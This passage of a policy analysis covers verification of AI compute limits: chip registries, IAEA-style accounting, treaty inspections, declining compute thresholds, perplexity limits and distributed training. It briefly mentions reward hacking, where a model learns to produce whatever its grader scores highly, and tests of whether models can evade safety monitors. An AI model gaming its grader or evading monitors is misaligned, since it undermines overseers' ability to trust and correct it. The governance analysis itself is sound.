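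Both Ansari and Baker's team conclude that today's chips are not secure enough to be used to monitor their owners, but they differ on what to build first. Ansari would start with features inside or attached to new chips, while Baker's team thinks separate devices are the best way to monitor chips already in use. Separate devices seem more promising for an agreement in the next few years, because owners already have millions of chips and would not replace them just to satisfy inspectors.

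Progress has been slow even there. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of companion processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. By April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had made one and tested it against physical attack.

The six layers also don't fit MIRI's limits well. Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, but two thousand H100s working for two months would do about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times what MIRI's draft allows. The scheme would suit a treaty that capped training at 10^26 operations much better than one that capped it at 10^24.

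### If one chip in a hundred is missing

If a register had missed 1% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, 220,000 would be unaccounted for. At Meta's speed of about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, in 90 days they could do

$$220{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s}) \approx 7 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. That is 18 times the compute of Llama 3.1 and about 700 times MIRI's limit.

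The stock is now much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would bring the total to about 45 million by the end of the year. That total leaves out other companies' chips and doesn't subtract old ones. One percent of it is 450,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. If the error rate stays the same, the hidden computing power grows in proportion to the stock.

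A negotiator could also start from the limit and work out how accurate the register has to be:

| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 90 days | As a share of 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

No register will be accurate to one chip in 140,000, so under MIRI's limit a chip count could rule out large violations, but whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to find small ones. A limit of 10^26 would be more realistic for a register to verify, though still demanding.

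These figures overstate the danger from ordinary mistakes. Typing errors, dead chips and lost paperwork would affect thousands of owners. Even if those owners still had the missing chips, they couldn't combine them into one cluster. A shortfall is dangerous only if one government or company controls a large share of the missing chips.

The smuggled chips in China, about 3% of the world's stock, fit that description better. The buyers broke no Chinese law and could safely declare the chips to their own government. But the Chinese government could then leave some of them out of the register it gave to the United States, and no seller's record would show where they were. An agreement would need a separate count of these chips, perhaps with a promise that nobody would face American charges for declaring them.

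### How nuclear inspectors deal with missing material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have faced a similar problem for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid, they regularly calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. So inspectors work out how large a difference measurement errors could explain. If the MUF is within that range, they don't treat it as evidence of theft. If it is larger, they ask the operator to explain it, measure again and look for material left in the equipment. If they still can't explain it, the agency's board may refer the country to the United Nations Security Council.

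This method can't rule out a dangerous loss at a very large plant. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Its standard for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, is a measurement error of about 1%. A plant that extracts 8 tonnes a year could lose 80 kilograms within that error, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, sensors and seals that show whether someone has opened a container. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures showing that it has over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals worldwide.

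An AI agreement could copy this combination of counting, seals and follow-up questions. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that an unconvincing explanation could lead to a closer inspection of the suspect site, then more intrusive checks, then a temporary shutdown of some clusters. These steps would let inspectors respond to a discrepancy without accusing a government of cheating each time.

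Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, much as the IAEA counts sealed fuel rods, and a shortfall can't be put down to measurement error.

Otherwise, nuclear inspectors mostly have the easier job. Plutonium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, and inspectors can pick up traces of past work by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Chips give off no radiation, and a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that hasn't. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, while the number of chips needed for a banned run depends on how long the run lasts. And a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied to other data centers within hours, so inspectors who found a banned run three months late might find the chips but not the model.

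### What has to be ready before anyone signs

The inventories need to start earliest because each year without factory records adds millions of chips that inspectors will later have to trace through resellers. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before an agreement takes effect. The United States could begin with a confidential register of its own chips. It would then have an inventory to declare when an agreement took effect, and American officials would learn how large the errors in their own count are.

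Measuring devices also take years to develop, because each side has to be sure that the other hasn't hidden a transmitter or an off-switch in them. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both countries inspect, taking apart randomly chosen devices to check that they match the design. Measuring every chip that Nvidia makes in 2026 would take 5.9 million sensors. If the chips went into racks of 72, one sensor per rack would take only about 82,000, but the margin of error would be larger.

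If each country kept two inspectors on duty day and night at each of 100 large data centers, the two countries would also need about 2,000 inspectors in total, since each post takes roughly five people to fill. The inspectors would have to understand AI clusters well enough to notice when an operator was misleading them, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies they would inspect. The United States could train the first teams at home or in friendly countries, where mistakes would do little diplomatic harm.

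Work on new security features inside chips can wait. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, and the draft gives governments another fallback by requiring owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't check. Tracking clusters of 16 to 100 chips can also wait, because they work so slowly. Negotiators could leave the exact limits until late in the talks, but they would need to know whether they wanted something near 10^24 or 10^26 before deciding how many sensors and inspectors to pay for.

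### Spying, military sites and secret factories

Companies would worry most about their secrets. A developer's code and model parameters can be worth billions of dollars, and a foreign inspector would work a few metres from them. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests in a small, jointly guarded data center. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected country would control the building and everything that left it. The only output would be a short answer, such as whether a run had stayed below the limit.

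MIRI's draft gives much less protection. Developers would have to show the technical body all the code and data for medium-sized runs and give it copies of the model on request. The body would then pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. The damage would be limited because these runs would be small by today's standards and use only approved techniques. Even so, American companies would have good reason to prefer the jointly guarded data center.

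Military data centers are harder to check. The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but these are the sites where a government could most easily hide a banned run. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain factories and could weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. The same arrangement at a data center would show how many chips went in and how much power they used, but not what they computed.

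Each country could instead have a fixed allowance of chips that nobody inspects. Under a training limit of 10^26 operations, an allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents might be tolerable, because those chips would need more than nine months to reach the limit. Under MIRI's limit, the allowance could be at most a few hundred chips, which no large military would accept.

A government might also make chips in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of that market, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center, and production would stop at any factory they couldn't monitor.

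This is convincing for a secret factory built from scratch but less so for an existing one. If 1% of Huawei's expected output for 2026 went missing before it was registered, those 8,800 H100-equivalents could do 27 times the banned amount of training in 90 days. Inspectors would need permanent access to Chinese chip and memory factories, and China would surely demand the same in Taiwan and the United States.

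Verification could also give one country power over another. The draft would allow the technical body to use remote off-switches, and its commentary mentions switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear plants and expects many states to refuse such switches. China would probably refuse, given its suspicions about Nvidia's H20. States would more easily accept sensors that only measure, and an agreement could work without the switches.

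A country that decided to leave the agreement could act quickly. The draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal of large clusters, but a government determined to break the agreement might expel the inspectors. Colossus 2 could then do 10^27 operations in about 20 days. Verification would warn other countries immediately, but they would have only weeks to respond.

### What Washington and Beijing have done so far

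Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. This is more a hope than an argument, though rivals have cooperated after a scare before. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggest that a near-disaster with AI could have a similar effect.

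The United States and China reached a narrow understanding in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it includes no inspections. Since then, their main steps on AI chips and technology have been controls aimed at each other, including the American rule on rented chips and China's draft export controls in autumn 2026. China might well ask for looser American controls in exchange for letting inspectors in, and the United States would find it hard to agree while smuggled chips remained uncounted.

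Some of the preparations require no agreement on limits. MIRI's staged plan starts with joint declarations and research on verification. The two governments would then set up secure channels between officials, confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers, and notify each other before very large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of nuclear bases even though each could have used the list to plan an attack. Exchanging lists of the largest AI sites would reveal less, because satellites can already see most of them. Each side could also check the other's list against its own estimates before having to rely on it.

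## What remains of tracking when the same ability needs less computing power?

A training limit of 10^26 operations, in a law or a treaty, is a proxy for a level of ability that worries the people who set it. Each year developers reach that level with fewer operations, but the limit stays the same. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. If Anthropic counts operations the way California does, most of its 2026 models are below the state's threshold.

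### Four ways to spend less on training

A better training method is one way to get the same ability with less computing power. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, need less computation for each token. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. A smaller model called Chinchilla did better than a larger one with the same compute because it learned from more text.

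Better data can save even more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

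Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, so the split may not hold for a run a million times larger. They suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. Better recipes may have mattered mainly because they kept very large runs from breaking down.

A developer can also copy from a stronger model, which is called distillation. It trains a smaller model on the stronger one's answers. Suppose the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 billion tokens of answers:

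$$6 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{9}) = 1.8 \times 10^{21}$$

That is less than 1/5,000 of the EU's threshold. But the developer needs a trained small model to start from and a strong model to copy, so someone has to do a large training run first.

Finally, a developer can use more computation on each answer without adding any to training. The model can write out long reasoning before it replies, or attempt a problem a hundred times and submit the best attempt.

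### Training compute and the price of use

Developers pay to train a model once, but running it costs money every time. Training and running costs have fallen at different rates, and only training compute counts towards a threshold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for training. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, usually rounded to threefold, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

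Leading companies are now rumoured to make training about ten times more efficient each year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how a company would calculate such a gain. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about threefold. Part of that gain comes from the larger run, because some methods help more as runs grow. If the company had tried its new methods at the 2025 size, it might have found a gain of only 2.5 times.

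The lower figure applies to a developer that wants last year's ability on a modest budget. Davidson expects the difference to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and their runs don't grow much in that time. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish the data.

The price of using a model has fallen faster. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, much faster than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that also vary widely. In one, token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year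 on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

A 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean that developers need only one-thirteenth of the training compute, because prices also fall when chips improve, when providers serve more customers per chip, or when competition cuts their profits. Developers can even lower the price of running a model by training it with more compute. Patel and Han write that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's balance would suggest, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

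### How long a threshold lasts

If an ability takes *C*₀ operations today and methods improve by a factor *g* each year, it will take *C*₀/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. It reaches a lower level *C*₁ when

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

| Yearly gain *g* | Basis | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of the range from Ho and colleagues | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
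| 3 | About their middle estimate | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5.3 | Fast end of their range | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | Rumours about leading companies | 1 year | 2 years |

A government could keep tracking models with the same ability by lowering its computing threshold, but if training efficiency triples every year, it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually. Each cut would make more developers subject to tracking, many of them far behind the frontier.

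Treaty inspectors would have a harder time if the same ability needed fewer chips. Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100-equivalents. If efficiency improved threefold each year, about 1,200 could produce the same ability after three years. If it improved tenfold each year, 32 could, only twice the number that MIRI's draft agreement lets anyone keep in an undeclared building.

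Electricity use would fall even faster than computing needs, because the work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes a 100-megawatt site to train today would take about 21 megawatts in a year and 4 megawatts in two. Analysts using satellite images already tend to miss sites under 100 megawatts.

### Who gains from efficiency?

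These calculations follow one fixed ability, but the leading developers keep improving their models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford a given ability. The "performance effect" is that every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

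They illustrate this with three developers that have large, medium and small budgets. The largest reaches a new ability first. Further efficiency gains bring it within the medium developer's budget, but by then the largest has moved on to something better. The small developer follows later. So if a dangerous ability needs a lot of compute at first, it should appear at a company that governments already watch, which would give those governments some time to prepare before it spread.

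Newer evidence supports the part about leaders. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale. They compared designs at the performance that a transformer, today's standard design, reaches with a tiny training run of 10^15 operations. At that level, all the innovations they tested cut the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an older design called the LSTM. Ho and colleagues' rate, compounded from 2012 to 2023, gives a factor of about 90,000. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text accounts for most of the rest.

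Developers with the biggest runs therefore get the most from new methods. The threshold formula is also too pessimistic about small clusters, since *g* is smaller for smaller runs. The figure of 32 chips above is an extrapolation that probably fails long before it gets that low. But Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long stretches of minor refinement broken by rare changes of design, so a threshold might work for years and then become obsolete within months.

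Access has spread faster than the formula suggests. The best downloadable models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several tests, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Companies with far more chips trained these models, and users only had to download them. A government could have learned of the original training run from a report or a cloud bill, but a register of data center chips won't include the home gaming computers that can run the model.

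Training runs alone reveal the leading developers less reliably than Pilz, Heim and Brown expected, since Anthropic is at the frontier with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations. The company could keep a single run under a threshold, but anyone who counted its chips or added up its cloud bills would still notice it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

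### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small new models often beat much larger old ones, and many of the improvements come from better data, distillation or extra computation when the model is used, which add little or nothing to training compute. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so any threshold written into law would be a guess. She preferred thresholds that move with the field and that regulators combine with other measures of risk.

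Defenders of compute thresholds, including Lennart Heim, reply that a threshold should be only a first filter. A developer can easily estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. A threshold also exempts nearly every small company from paperwork. Tests of the finished model would then determine whether it needs stricter rules.

Hooker's objections are strong against a threshold that alone decides whether a model is dangerous. They are weaker against a filter, because the developer of a harmless model that gets caught only has to do some paperwork. But a filter's serious failures are the dangerous models it misses, and those become more common as training needs less computing power. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a filter at 10^26 now misses much of what it was meant to catch.

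The EU's lower threshold should last longer, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A rule that applied to developers instead of individual training runs would be more durable, because it would still work after a breakthrough in training methods. A company that used at least, say, 10^27 operations a year on all its research and training would have to report all its most capable models, however little compute each one took. Regulators could check the company's total against its cloud bills and job records.

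### Limiting perplexity instead

OpenAI has proposed measuring how good the model is, whatever compute went into it. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, before each token, gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the *i*th token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens

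$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A lower score is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). A model that gave the right token a probability of 37% every time would get the same score.

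Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor their models. One milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They proposed a series of limits, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

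This is clearly better than a compute threshold in one respect. A developer that finds a better training method gets a lower perplexity from the same chips, so it reaches a perplexity limit sooner, whereas it could stay under a compute threshold. OpenAI's data also suggest that a warning would be timely. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the AI testing group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the company's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

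OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change in speed is partly an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The blogger doubts Ord's explanation.

Its more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just short of GPT-4's score, it would have been a major obstacle, but a limit slightly beyond that score would have allowed nearly three years of progress.

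Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but argued against relying on log-perplexity. His best evidence, as Faisal relates, comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a log-perplexity between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 has a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

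The gains from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. This training has its own safety problems, because a model can learn to produce whatever its grader scores highly. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods.

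Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 900 for each. The model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test texts.

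Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about cheating. A developer could build a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity would be infinite the first time a Z came up. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the limit, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could add other limits later.

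Kaplan would replace a single limit with three measurements: a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but each is harder to define than perplexity. Pachocki had acknowledged that his measure doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, so the two companies disagree less than they seem to in this exchange. A sensible agreement would use perplexity alongside Kaplan's measurements.

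Somebody has to test the model itself, with the developer's cooperation, to get these numbers, because chip registries, power meters and satellites can't provide them. Kaplan proposes basing auditors inside the companies. A government that relied on capability limits would need these auditors at every leading developer, including those in China.

### How many agents the chips can run

Counting chips still gives outsiders a limit on how much work AI can do at once. An agent, a model that works through long tasks on its own, has to write tokens, and a chip can write only so many a second. The number of agents *A* that a group of chips can run is

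$$A \approx \frac{N \cdot w}{s}$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *w* the tokens each can write in a second, and *s* the tokens an agent writes in a second. If a chip writes 1,000 tokens a second, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of linked groups of chips, and an agent writes 50, each chip can run about 20 agents. Huawei's Horinger campus could then run about 1.6 million agents and Colossus 2 about 30 million. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could run 20,000, enough to do serious harm but too few to match a leading developer's research.

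This limit also applies to the abilities that developers get by spending more computation on each answer. If a model needs a hundred attempts to solve a problem that a better-trained model solves in one, the same chips will solve a hundredth as many problems. A developer that uses less computation for training therefore needs more chips later to run the model, and a registry would list them.

Smaller models and better software let each chip generate more tokens, which raises the limit on agents. Chips that could run 20,000 agents this year could run 60,000 or more the next. But every country can use these improvements, so one with seven times its rival's chips can still run about seven times as many copies of the same model. Officials can also keep *w* up to date without any company's secrets by timing the best downloadable model on a single server every few months.

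## What happens to tracking when training is spread over many sites?

A count of a country's chips is valid wherever the chips are, but many of the methods described so far cover one site at a time. Satellite analysts measure buildings, and the American rule on rented chips applies to a data center or a linked group of data centers. These methods work well because developers have kept the chips for a large training run close together, which is becoming less necessary.

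### Why the chips sit together

A developer trains a model in many thousands of steps. In each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The groups then average their changes before any of them starts the next step. Each group has about as many changes to share as the model has parameters. Most large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips in a group hold different parts and pass results back and forth within each step.

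All this needs very fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that chips in one server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers at tens of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads less than a hundredth of a gigabyte a second. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that at such speeds, each training step for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 8 days of sending and receiving data. Its 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

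The chips also have to wait for one another, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Meta's engineers dealt with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, or about one every three hours. Repairs and restarts are much easier when one company owns all the machines and its staff can walk over to them.

### Sharing less often

Low-communication training lets each group work alone for many steps before it shares anything. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every group starts with the same parameters, *θ*, and trains its own copy on its own text for *H* steps. Group *m* then has slightly different parameters, *θ*ₘ. The *M* groups average their differences from the starting point:

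$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right)$$

They use this average to update the shared model, moving it partly in the direction of earlier updates. Each group then continues training from the updated model.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes, so one update is 20 gigabytes. Over 100,000 steps, a group that shares after every step sends 2 million gigabytes. A group that shares every 50 steps makes 2,000 exchanges and sends 40,000 gigabytes, one-fiftieth as much. Both groups do the same amount of computation. Douillard, Feng and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training with eight groups that communicated 500 times less.

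Each exchange is still 20 gigabytes, so the connection sits idle for long periods and is then overloaded. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while the chips keep training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the groups no longer have to keep pace with one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. A group that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could also drop failed machines. Models trained by the two methods scored almost the same on tests.

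Google has also tried this outside a simulation, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to the company's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. But Llama 3.1 is more than 30 times as large, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works equally well at the frontier.

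### One company with several data centers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, while in decentralised training, many owners contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge.

Large companies already train models across several buildings or sites, and they don't need DiLoCo to do it. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in one building but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Meta arranged the work so that only 11% of the traffic crossed between buildings. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters at two sites about 1,000 km apart and kept more than 96% of its single-site speed.

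Developers would spread training over many sites mainly to get enough electricity. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of chips, more than the power grid can supply in one place. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* set out a design for a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. ("Decentralized" here means what Kryś and colleagues call "distributed".) Each site would be next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites. In 100 days, they could perform 5 × 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as the largest run at the time.

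The sites would share updates after every step, as in ordinary training. Each step would take about 5 seconds of computing, and Epoch AI allowed 250 milliseconds for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km through fibre, so most of the 250 milliseconds would be spent sending the data. The exchanges would add at most five days to the run.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. The network estimate may be too low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an analyst who said Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, though Microsoft may also want the fibre for other purposes. Even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost of the buildings and servers.

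Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt, because they are simpler to run and suit any training method. Colossus 2 and Amazon's site in New Carlisle are both about that size.

Spreading a run over such sites would hardly hide it. Satellite analysts tend to miss data centers that use less than 100 megawatts, but the smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would use 300. A chip registry would list millions of chips under one owner or a few. Outsiders might not know that the sites were working on the same model, but American permits for thousands of kilometres of new fibre would strongly suggest it.

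A government with dozens of small sites is harder to track, because satellite images might reveal few of them. Outsiders would then have to rely on records of chip sales, informants and, under a treaty, inspectors.

### Many owners, one model

Covenant-72B is the largest model that its developers know of from a run over the ordinary internet. Anyone with suitable chips could join or leave, and a public blockchain coordinated the work. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

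$$6 \times (72.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. That is about half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. The gap is smaller for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used at most about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

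Participants shared an update every 30 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each update contained only the largest one in 64 of the changes, in compressed form, which made it 146 times smaller. The software kept the rest and added them to later updates. Each participant therefore sent more than 4,000 times less data than if it had shared everything after every step. The proposal to make large runs impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips allowed for only a hundredfold saving, so the links would have to be slower or the groups smaller.

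Covenant-72B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and used a little over half as much compute. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Llama 2's 65.6%, but 75.9% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, against Llama 2's 80.4%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Covenant-72B may have learned from better text, so training over the internet could still have reduced its quality.

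Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips to join. That is equivalent to about 20 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the draft treaty's registration limit, which is the equivalent of 16 H100s.

Pluralis Research has since shown that home computers can take part too. Its system, Agora, splits the model into seven parts so that each participant needs to hold only one. Avraham and colleagues used it to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed text at 63% of the speed of a conventional H100 cluster with the same nominal computing power. But the run used only about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, a small fraction of Covenant-72B's total.

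### Can these networks catch up?

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. In December 2025 the largest completed decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough chips to keep up that pace. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was the largest project of its kind. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Bitcoin's network, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment, roughly what a gigawatt of AI data center costs. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow by a factor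 of 30 to 3,000. Growth at the high end would bring them to the level of 2025's best models, but growth at the low end would leave them far behind.

Larger networks also waste more computation, because each group's copy of the model drifts in its own direction between exchanges. Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo behaves as models and the number of groups grow. Epoch AI concludes from their results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run with *M* groups would need

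$$1.5^{\log_8 M}$$

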